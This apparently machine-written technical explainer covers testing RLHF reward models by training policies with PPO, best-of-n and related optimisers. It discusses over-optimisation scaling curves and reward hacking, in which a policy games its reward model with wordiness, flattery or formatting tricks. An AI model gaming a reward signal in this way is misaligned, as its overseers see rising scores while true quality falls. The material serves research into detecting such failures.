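# Evaluating a Reward Model by PPO Fine-Tuning: Downstream Generalisation and Reward Hacking

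## What is a reward model, and why test it by training a policy?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into a useful assistant. People cannot grade every response the language model writes during training, so they compare a limited number of responses and a reward model learns to predict those comparisons. Its scores are then used in place of human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the process into three stages: fine-tuning on responses written by people, training the reward model, and optimising the language model against it. For the last stage, many developers use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning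 algorithm that raises expected reward in small, limited steps.

There are two broad ways to judge a reward model. One is to take pairs of responses that people have already compared and count how often the reward model gives the preferred response a higher score. The other, which takes more compute, is to train a language model to maximise those scores and measure how good the language model becomes. The two methods can give very different results for the same reward model, even in an example small enough to work out by hand.

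### Learning from pairs

A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The person comparing them preferred the second answer, so it is labelled "chosen" and the first "rejected". The label records only which answer was preferred. The second answer could have won because it was right, because it was longer or because it sounded careful, and only other pairs can help distinguish between these reasons.

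To turn such labels into scores, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

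loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by two, so the pairs that the model gets wrong affect training most. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt would change nothing, so a score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own.

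A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number instead of probabilities for the next word. Training then adjusts the whole network.

A reward model can be tested with little compute on pairs that the developers kept out of training. The model scores both responses, and the pair counts as correct if the chosen response gets the higher score. Accuracy is the share of correct pairs, and guessing would give 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) instead gives most prompts one right response and three wrong ones, and the right one must score highest, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes the evaluation of reward models as dependent on accuracy on human-labelled pairs.

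In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define accuracy relative to a distribution over pairs, which the everyday definition leaves out. Accuracy is then the probability that the scores order a pair drawn from that distribution the same way as true quality does. The same reward model can therefore have quite different accuracies on different distributions.

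### From a score to a target

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In RLHF, the language model is the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities.

KL divergence measures how far training has shifted the policy's response probabilities. To compute it, we draw many responses from the trained policy, divide each one's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, take the natural logarithm, and average the results. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. If the trained policy always gave a single response that the starting policy gave 2% of the time, the divergence would be log 50, or about 3.9 nats.

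Developers rarely maximise the score alone, because a policy that drifts far from its starting point may find weaknesses in the reward model. The usual objective is

average reward − λ × KL divergence,

where λ (lambda) sets the price of moving. A large λ keeps the policy close to home. A small one lets the optimiser press hard.

Best-of-n sampling optimises the reward model's score without any training. It samples n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so a larger n selects more strongly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute its KL divergence from the original policy as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites later theory that this figure is an upper bound.

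### When score and quality part

The proxy reward is the score from the reward model used to train the policy. The gold reward is the measure an experiment treats as true quality, which may be human votes, checked correctness or the score from a stronger reward model. Gao and colleagues used a stronger reward model because collecting enough human labels was too expensive. They had one large reward model label pairs in place of humans, trained the proxy reward models on those labels, and used the large model's scores as the gold reward. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) describe the problem in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, nobody observes the gold reward outside such experiments. Even within them, the gold reward is only as good as the method used to measure it, and Wahi asks every study to state what its independent evaluation actually measures.

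Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In reward hacking, the policy earns reward by doing something that the reward model overrates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists wordiness, flattery and formatting tricks among the common forms. Wordiness is the simplest example. If the chosen answers in the training pairs tended to be long, the reward model can score answers higher just for being long, and it is easier for the policy to add sentences than to answer correctly.

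Hacking and over-optimisation often occur together, but they are separate. As Wahi points out, an exploit may be present from the start, or may raise the proxy reward while quality stays the same. A policy can also pad its answers while improving them, so that their average quality still rises.

Researchers disagree about what counts as reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, model an automated judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. They define hacking as optimisation that increases the bias while true quality stays the same or falls. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a stricter definition, which requires that the proxy correlate with true reward on the starting policy's own behaviour and that optimisation leave true reward lower than it was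 at the start. The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, and the second excludes policies that are merely mediocre. A drawback is that a policy can exploit its reward model quite heavily and still not count as hacking.

### Three responses

An appendix to the economics paper *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) has a small example that shows how these ideas fit together. In it, a policy has only three possible responses to a prompt.

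| Response | Starting probability | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature. A and B have little of that feature, and C has a lot. For example, C could be a long, confident answer that is mostly wrong.

This reward model does well when tested on responses from the starting policy, even though it gives its highest score to the worst response, C. Among pairs of distinct responses sampled from that policy, 92% compare A with B, and the reward model orders these correctly. It gets every pair containing C wrong, but those make up less than 8% of the total. Its correlation with the gold reward over the policy's responses is 0.88.

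The best possible policy for the objective above gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(proxy reward / λ). Gans gives the gold reward at the start, 0.743, and its limit as λ shrinks to zero, 0.4. The formula gives the values in between. These are exact optima, calculated without PPO or any other training algorithm.

| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL divergence (nats) | Accuracy on this policy's own pairs |
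|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.035 | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 | 0% |
| 0.004 | 0.142 | 0.000 | 0.858 | 0.637 | 0.471 | 3.05 | 0% |

At first, optimisation works as intended. A displaces B, and the gold reward rises to a peak of about 0.86 near λ = 0.035. After that, B is almost gone, so the policy can gain more proxy reward only by replacing A with C, and the gold reward falls to 0.47. The proxy reward rises from the first row to the last, but between the peak and the last row it gains less than 0.02 while the gold reward loses 0.39. Anyone watching only the proxy reward would therefore see a healthy run levelling off.

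The share of C has more than tripled by the time the gold reward peaks. The policy is already producing more of what the reward model overrates, but the average gold reward doesn't show this because the gain from moving from B to A is larger than the loss from C. At λ = 0.01 over-optimisation is under way, but the gold reward of 0.784 is still above the starting 0.743, so this would not yet count as hacking under the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, though it would at λ = 0.004.

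Best-of-n has the same problem. With four samples, the gold reward is 0.84. With a hundred, at least one sample is very likely to be C, which the reward model scores highest, so the gold reward falls to 0.47.

### What a fixed set of pairs cannot show

The last column of the table explains most of the failure. The reward model never changes, but its accuracy falls from 92% to zero because the pairs change. A fixed test measures its accuracy on responses from an earlier source, while training applies it to on-policy responses, which are sampled from the current policy. Razin and colleagues therefore warn that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the benchmark's prompts or responses differ much from those in training.

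A larger test set can still miss rare errors. If C were a hundred times rarer, a test of a thousand pairs would on average include fewer than one pair containing C, and accuracy would be above 99.9%. The optimal policy would still converge on C as λ shrank, though this would take more KL divergence. Random sampling finds errors in proportion to how common they are under the starting policy, whereas optimisation finds the ones that the reward model scores highly.

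Accuracy also gives every error the same weight, a limitation that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) highlights. Suppose the proxy ranked A first but swapped B and C. It would still get some pairs wrong, but hard optimisation would lead to A and a gold reward of 0.9. An error at the top of the ranking, where optimisation leads, lowers the gold reward far more than one at the bottom. Wahi gives an even milder case, in which a proxy adds the same constant to every true score. It gets every score wrong, but this is harmless because it still ranks all responses correctly.

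Gans built the example to fail, so it doesn't show how often real reward models give a bad response the highest score. One reason to train a policy is to look for such failures in a real reward model. Training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, including ones that nobody thought to put in a test set, and measuring the gold reward afterwards helps show whether those responses are good.

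*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes training a policy and judging its output as the typical way to evaluate a reward model, but calls it expensive and noisy. The result depends on the choice of algorithm, the policy's architecture, the amount of compute and other settings, so a poor policy may be due more to the training run than to the reward model. If human approval is the basis for both training the reward model and grading the finished policy, the evaluation will also miss responses that fool people, however long the policy is trained.

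## How is a reward model tested with PPO, step by step?

The test consists of an ordinary PPO training run for each reward model, and an independent judge then grades the resulting policies. Many settings unrelated to the reward model also affect how good a policy becomes, so the details of the run matter when interpreting the result.

### One PPO update

PPO treats a response as a series of choices. Each choice adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the prompt and the text so far.

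Each PPO update starts with the policy generating responses to a batch of prompts. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 64 prompts per update and generated one response of up to 1,024 tokens for each. Generating responses took more than 95% of the training time.

The reward model then scores each finished response, and PPO credits the score to the last token. The reward model can output a number at every token, but PPO uses only the one at the end-of-text token. In a summarisation example from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), the reward model gave −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the end-of-text token, so PPO used 0.65. A response that hits the length limit has no end-of-text token. Ivison and colleagues gave such responses a fixed reward of −10, so a small part of the training signal came from a rule rather than the reward model.

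Next comes the KL penalty. For each token, PPO takes the log of its probability under the current policy, subtracts the log of its probability under the starting policy, and multiplies the difference by λ. Summed over the tokens of a response, this turns the objective into

average of [ r(x, y) − λ × log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy and π₀ the starting policy. It is the same objective as before, written out for single responses. Suppose the reward model gives a response 2.0, and the current policy is 55 times as likely as the starting policy to write it. The log of 55 is 4.0, so with λ = 0.05 the penalty comes to 0.2 and the response earns 1.8.

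Whether 1.8 is good depends on how much reward the policy usually gets on that prompt. PPO therefore trains another network, the value model or critic, to predict from an unfinished response how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a token is the reward that followed minus this prediction. Suppose the value model predicted 1.4 just before a token in the middle of the response, and half of the penalty fell on that token and later ones. The reward that followed was 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9, so the advantage is +0.5. Most implementations refine this with generalised advantage estimation, which mixes this figure with estimates based on the value model's later predictions. The mixture is less noisy, but errors in the value model affect it.

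Finally, the policy takes a step. PPO maximises the clipped objective

average over tokens of min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ).

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. The table shows the calculation for a token that had a probability of 0.20 when sampled.

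| Advantage | New probability | ρ | ρA | Clipped ρ × A | Objective | Effect on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.22 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Raises the probability further |
| +0.5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| −0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.40 | −0.40 | None |
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.75 | Lowers the probability |

With a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the token's probability reaches 0.24, so the token no longer contributes to the policy update. With a negative advantage, the limit is 0.16. The last row shows a token whose probability rose despite a negative advantage, for instance because of changes made for other tokens. In this case the minimum selects the unclipped value, so the token still contributes a gradient that lowers its probability.

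The clip compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty compares it with the starting policy. Because the clip's reference version changes with every batch, the policy can still move far from the starting policy over hundreds of batches, and only the KL penalty discourages this. With Ivison and colleagues' default settings, the clip should have almost no effect. They took one gradient step per batch, and at that step the new and old probabilities are the same, so ρ is 1. Taking several passes over each batch made their training unstable.

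### The test protocol

To compare reward models, a researcher gives each one its own PPO run and holds everything else fixed: the starting policy, the training prompts, the number of sampled responses and the optimiser's settings. Malik and colleagues did this for 17 reward models, starting every run from the same 8-billion-parameter policy. They included only reward models that used the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement.

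During each run the researcher saves checkpoints, which are copies of the policy at different stages. The best checkpoint depends on the measure and is not always the last. When Ivison and colleagues trained a policy for three passes over the prompts, its score on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, peaked about halfway through the first pass. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, peaked at the end of that pass. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares answers, was still improving after that.

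A judge then grades the checkpoints, ideally on prompts the policy did not train on. The judge should have played no part in training, including in producing the reward model's training data. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 never scored a response during PPO, but it had supplied the preferences used to train the reward model. They found that the score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 as its judge, was highest with the weakest KL penalty they plotted, although the maths score had dropped by then. They attributed this to GPT-4's role in both the preference data and the evaluation. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, graded dialogue policies with a separate reward model kept out of training, and also had GPT-4 compare answers. For code and mathematics, running the program or checking the final answer avoids most of the problem.

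### Reward scales, seeds and tuning

Reward models differ in how widely their scores spread, which affects training because λ sets a penalty in units of reward. Multiplying every score by ten changes the best policy in the same way as dividing λ by ten. In the three-response example from Gans, the optimal policy at λ = 0.035 had a gold reward of 0.86. Multiplying the proxy rewards by 3.5 without changing λ gives the optimal policy for λ = 0.01, which has a gold reward of 0.78, even though the reward model still ranks the three responses in the same order.

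Most PPO implementations normalise advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports that this keeps the size of the gradient roughly constant. It does not make reward models comparable, because the advantages already contain the KL penalty. Normalising rescales the score and the penalty together, so the balance between them stays the same.

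A better remedy is to rescale the scores. The researcher can score a fixed set of responses from the starting policy, then shift and stretch each reward model's scores so that all the models have the same average and standard deviation on that set. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes the software that Wen and colleagues used, lists reward normalisation among its tricks for stable training. However, if a reward model can barely tell the responses apart, stretching its scores mostly amplifies noise. Setting λ to zero, as Wen and colleagues did in their main experiments, removes most of the problem, but then nothing keeps the policy close to its starting point.

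Some studies find that reward scale matters little. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports similar training patterns with and without one form of reward scaling. Ivison and colleagues left scores unnormalised and describe PPO as quite robust to differences in range. However, runs at different scales may be stable but not comparable. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, the best KL coefficient depended on the reward model. A policy trained on a 13-billion-parameter reward model got much worse as the penalty shrank, while one trained on a 70-billion-parameter reward model did well at lower values. They attribute this to larger reward models being harder to over-optimise. That may be right, but a narrower spread of scores in the larger model would produce a similar pattern, and the runs don't show which explanation is correct. The severity of the fixed −10 for unfinished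 responses also depends on scale, since it is a severe penalty next to scores between 0 and 1 and a mild one next to scores between −20 and 20.

PPO needs to be run with several random seeds for each reward model. The seed determines the order of the prompts and which tokens the policy samples, so two runs with otherwise identical settings produce different policies. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) ranks one training method above another only if its average score is higher by more than twice the standard error of the difference, and otherwise counts them as tied. Suppose the scores of policies trained on the same reward model vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With three seeds for each of two reward models, the standard error of the difference is 0.49, so a gap of less than about one point counts as a tie. For comparison, the four reward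 models that Ivison and colleagues tested with the same prompts produced policies with average scores between 61.6 and 62.8.

Repeating only the grading doesn't replace repeating the training, because it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. In their most compute-intensive setting, Wei and colleagues had enough compute for only one training run per configuration, and they calculated the standard error from eight passes of the evaluation. Wen and colleagues measured how well the accuracy ranking of their reward models matched the ranking of the PPO policies. They report a rank correlation of 0.61 in the main text but 0.48 in an appendix, although both describe the same reward models and the same zero KL penalty. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may come from variation between training runs.

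A researcher must also decide whether to tune PPO separately for each reward model. If the settings are identical, the comparison favours whichever reward model they suit best. Ivison and colleagues therefore used a KL coefficient of 0.05 with smaller reward models and 0.0325 with larger ones. Malik and colleagues reported the best intermediate checkpoint over several settings. They also repeated PPO with a second KL coefficient for the reward models that had done badly, to check that the first coefficient was not the cause. Such tuning shows how well a reward model can perform with well-chosen settings.

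Running PPO with several settings and seeds and keeping the best score takes a lot of compute, however. Three settings and three seeds for 17 reward models would mean 153 PPO runs. The best of many noisy scores is also too high on average, and reward models that get more attempts benefit more. Choosing the best checkpoint also hides over-optimisation, because a policy that improves and then collapses gets the same score as one that improves and stays there. A developer without a gold reward wouldn't know when to stop training, so may not be able to pick the best checkpoint in practice. Some of these problems are avoidable. In their maths experiments, Wei and colleagues chose checkpoints on 500 held-out problems and reported results on five other benchmarks. Giving every reward model the same number of attempts and reporting the final checkpoint alongside the best one would address much of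 the rest.

### Is the optimiser or the reward model to blame?

Wen and colleagues raise the main objection to the whole test, which is that grading the final policy cannot show whether a fault lies in the reward model or in the optimisation.

Experiments by Xu and colleagues show how large the second kind of fault can be. They trained a 34-billion-parameter code model using PPO, with a reward of 10 if its program passed all the tests for a problem and 0 otherwise. They used no learned reward model, and they call this feedback nearly perfect. They then changed only how PPO ran. The table gives the share of introductory problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, for which at least one of five attempts was correct.

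| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before PPO | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO, batch size 64 | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| With a larger batch as well | 42.3% |
| With a slowly updated reference policy as well | 44.4% |

Anyone who judged the reward by the basic run would have concluded that rewarding passed tests does harm. The last change lets the reference policy for the KL penalty follow the trained policy with a lag, which loosens the tie to the starting point. On a dialogue task with a learned reward model, basic PPO raised the evaluation score from 0.532 to 0.706, and the same three changes together raised it only to 0.718. The optimiser's effect therefore varies a lot from task to task, and a setup that works for dialogue can fail badly on code.

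The most direct control is to train another policy on the gold reward with the same settings. Wen and colleagues' normalised drop ratio is the gain in gold reward from training on the proxy, divided by the gain from training on the gold reward. If the starting policy has a gold reward of 1.0, the proxy-trained policy 2.5 and the gold-trained policy 3.0, the ratio is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. With a weaker optimiser, the two trained policies might reach only 1.3 and 1.4. The gain from the proxy is then one fifth as large, but the ratio is still 0.75, so the control corrects for the weaker optimiser.

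Their design also lets them run the control with little compute. They trained ten reward models on the same data, each with a different share of the labels flipped, and ran PPO once on each. They then used each model as the gold reward for the other nine, so ten runs gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold reward. Because the pairs share the same ten policies, they carry much less information than 90 separate experiments would.

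The control only works with a gold reward that a computer can calculate during training, such as code tests or a stronger reward model, rather than human votes. If training on the gold reward also fails, the ratio's denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little. Equal settings may still suit one reward better than the other. Wen and colleagues would have preferred to compare each policy with the best possible policy at the same KL divergence, but that policy is unknown, and KL divergence is hard to control during a run.

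The result also holds only for the amount of optimisation applied. In the three-response example, the reward model would have passed if training had stopped at the peak, although further training would have exposed its fault. A weak optimiser can therefore hide a bad reward model's faults as well as understate a good one's quality, and dividing by the gold-trained result does not correct for this.

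Tracking the proxy reward during training also helps and requires no extra computation. If it rose while the gold reward fell, the optimiser was working and the reward model overrated the outputs the policy learned to write. If it hardly moved, either the optimiser failed or the reward model gave nearly the same score to everything the policy wrote, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

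The value model is a less obvious link between the two causes. Ivison and colleagues start it from a copy of the reward model, and OpenRLHF does the same. Each reward model in the comparison then has its own value model, so part of the difference between two policies could come from how well their value models predict reward rather than from the reward models' scores. Starting every run from the same value model would remove this source of difference. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe, tried starting the value model from a general reward model and from an already trained policy.

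### Other optimisers

Of the alternatives to PPO, best-of-n sampling takes the least compute, and it involves no training that could go wrong. Ivison and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from the starting policy and had every reward model choose from the same responses, so any difference in results came from the reward models. But best-of-n can only choose among responses that the starting policy already writes. Wen and colleagues used 1,280 samples, which raises the limit on KL divergence to about 6.2 nats, compared with 1.8 for 16 samples. This took almost 35 million scored responses for ten reward models. If a reward model does well in best-of-n and badly in PPO, the optimiser may have failed, or PPO may have reached responses that the reward model misjudges and that best-of-n never produced.

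Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. It needs no reward model, so ordinary DPO cannot test one. In the iterative version, the policy writes new responses, a reward model decides which are better, DPO trains on those pairs, and the cycle repeats. This partly tests the reward model, but it uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 and a lead of 10 give the same label. Xu and colleagues also found that iterative DPO could give a very different result from PPO for the same reward. With the code tests as feedback, iterative DPO left the 34-billion-parameter model at 34.2% on the introductory problems, worse than before training, whereas well-tuned PPO reached 44.4%. Ordinary DPO is much faster than PPO. In the work by Ivison and colleagues, a DPO run took nine hours and a PPO run took three days, plus about ten hours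 to train the reward model.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) keep PPO's cycle of sampling, scoring and updating but drop the value model. Both sample several responses to the same prompt and compare their scores. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) notes that both methods give one advantage to a whole response, whereas PPO estimates one for each token.

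That division matters when the reward comes from a reward model. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.4. The best one gets an advantage of 1.2 from RLOO and 1.67 from GRPO. On another prompt the responses are nearly tied, with scores of 1.45, 1.47, 1.49 and 1.59. RLOO gives the best of these 0.12, but GRPO still gives it 1.67. Wei and colleagues warn that the division can put too much weight on uninformative groups, especially with continuous rewards, where the spread within a group can differ by orders of magnitude. For their main comparison on simulated control tasks, they used Dr. GRPO, a version without the division. In a test of reward models, GRPO corrects for differences in overall scale but also erases the difference between a confident preference and a negligible one.

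| Optimiser | What it uses from the reward model | Trains a policy | Needs a value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Which response scores highest | No | No |
| Iterative DPO | Which of two responses scores higher | Yes | No |
| PPO | Score compared with the value model's prediction | Yes | Yes |
| RLOO | Score compared with the other responses | Yes | No |
| GRPO | Score compared with the group, divided by its spread | Yes | No |

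### How far PPO is still in use

Early RLHF systems relied mostly on PPO, but it is now less dominant. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers have "largely abandoned critics" (value models) since DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO. They cite memory use, simplicity and unreliable value estimates as the reasons. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes GRPO as widely used for reasoning models and adds that PPO commonly needs a value model about as large as the policy. However, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still calls PPO the principal algorithm for RLHF, and *Bringing Value Models Back* calls PPO and its variants the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms for language models.

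These statements conflict less than they seem. *Bringing Value Models Back* treats GRPO and RLOO as variants of PPO that compute the advantage differently. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective, but many developers gave up the value model. Developers also often train reasoning models by checking their answers, while RLHF relies on a learned reward model, so different methods can dominate in the two areas. None of these sources counts training runs, though, and the largest companies mostly don't publish what they use internally.

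Interest in value models has also revived. Wei and colleagues compared the two ways of estimating advantages in more than 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO's value model helped when batches were small. On maths problems, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO tied or led at 1,024 and above. On longer terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at 2,048. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342).

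Those experiments do not directly show what would happen in a test of reward models, because the language models trained on checked answers or hidden tests instead of a reward model's scores. Both methods also shared an objective that replaces PPO's clip with a different rule for ignoring large changes. Still, the results make it risky to compare a PPO run from one study with a GRPO run from another, since which method performs better depends on batch size.

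The protocol stays almost the same when GRPO, RLOO or another method replaces PPO, with a fixed starting policy, fixed prompts, several seeds, an independent judge and a control run on the gold reward. Ivison and colleagues expect their findings to hold for REINFORCE-style methods, because these also depend on a good reward model and a set of prompts, but they did not test this. The numerical settings do not carry over, and the ranking of reward models may change. GRPO and PPO respond differently to the spread of scores, and iterative DPO ignores it, so a reward model that trains the best policy under one method could do worse than its rivals under another. A developer who plans to use GRPO should therefore run at least the final comparison with GRPO.

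## What happens to true quality as PPO pushes the reward score up?

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rises at first and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Researchers had noticed this before 2022, but nobody had traced the curve carefully until this study, which used a large reward model as the judge. Later studies of over-optimisation have copied its design.

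Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO and best-of-n, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards throughout. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. Rewards are reported on a scale where zero is the starting policy's average gold reward and one unit is one standard deviation of gold scores.

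### The fitted curves

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues plotted their results against its square root, d. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

PPO: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two formulas and between reward models. Broadly, a sets how fast quality improves and b sets how strongly the curve bends downwards.

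Setting the slope to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b). It returns to the starting quality at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. PPO peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b times d, and returns to the starting quality at 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The table shows both curves for invented constants (a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, a = 0.5 and b = 0.15 for PPO), which roughly reproduce the pattern in the experiments.

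| KL divergence (nats) | d | Samples best-of-n would need | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| 25 | 5 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 10 | out of reach | – | 1.55 |
| 400 | 20 | out of reach | – | 1.01 |

Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n formula more strictly than their PPO formula. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new results fell close to the curve. For PPO, they fitted the formula to the early part of each run and extrapolated, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula. The PPO formula also has an infinite slope at the starting point, so it is probably wrong for very small changes to the policy. They never found a satisfactory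 formula for the proxy reward.

Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation policies with DPO and two related methods, which have no separate reward model, and found the same rise and fall in quality as judged by GPT-4. The PPO formula fitted it well, but so did the best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the original experiments with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences, and much smaller proxies. They reproduced the trends for both PPO and best-of-n. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy that PPO had trained on a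 single reward model named the right one, then kept repeating that it was a major hub.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with best-of-n and a 12-million-parameter proxy. At n = 10 the winning response was a sponge, with a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a sentence about tornadoes, with −0.34, and at n = 30,000 it was a pothole, with 0.55. The gold model therefore scored the pothole above the sponge, the usual answer. Because its scores define quality in these experiments, the curves cannot show such errors. Gao and colleagues name the gap between their labels and what people want as the main limitation of the work.

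### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Under PPO, a was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while b fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Small and large reward models therefore give similar gains early in training and differ mainly in that the gains last longer with larger ones. The peak is very sensitive to b. With the invented constants above, lowering b from 0.15 to 0.125 raises the peak gold reward from 1.55 to 2.51 and moves it from 106 nats to about 400. A short PPO run could easily fail to show the difference between two such reward models.

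More training data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the constants followed no clean rule. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss from 0.693, the value for guessing, to only 0.686. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced it to 0.684, whereas a single pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to get past the threshold, but they mention that other internal results at OpenAI contradicted this, so the threshold may be specific to this setup.

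Policy size had little effect, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. This is surprising, because a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the reward model sooner.

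*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) supports the result on reward-model size but complicates the one on policy size. It trained policies with an iterative form of DPO instead of PPO, using reward models that compare two stories and write a verdict instead of giving a score. A 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold reward. Larger reward models generally trained better policies, even when the reward model was already larger than the policy. However, among reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

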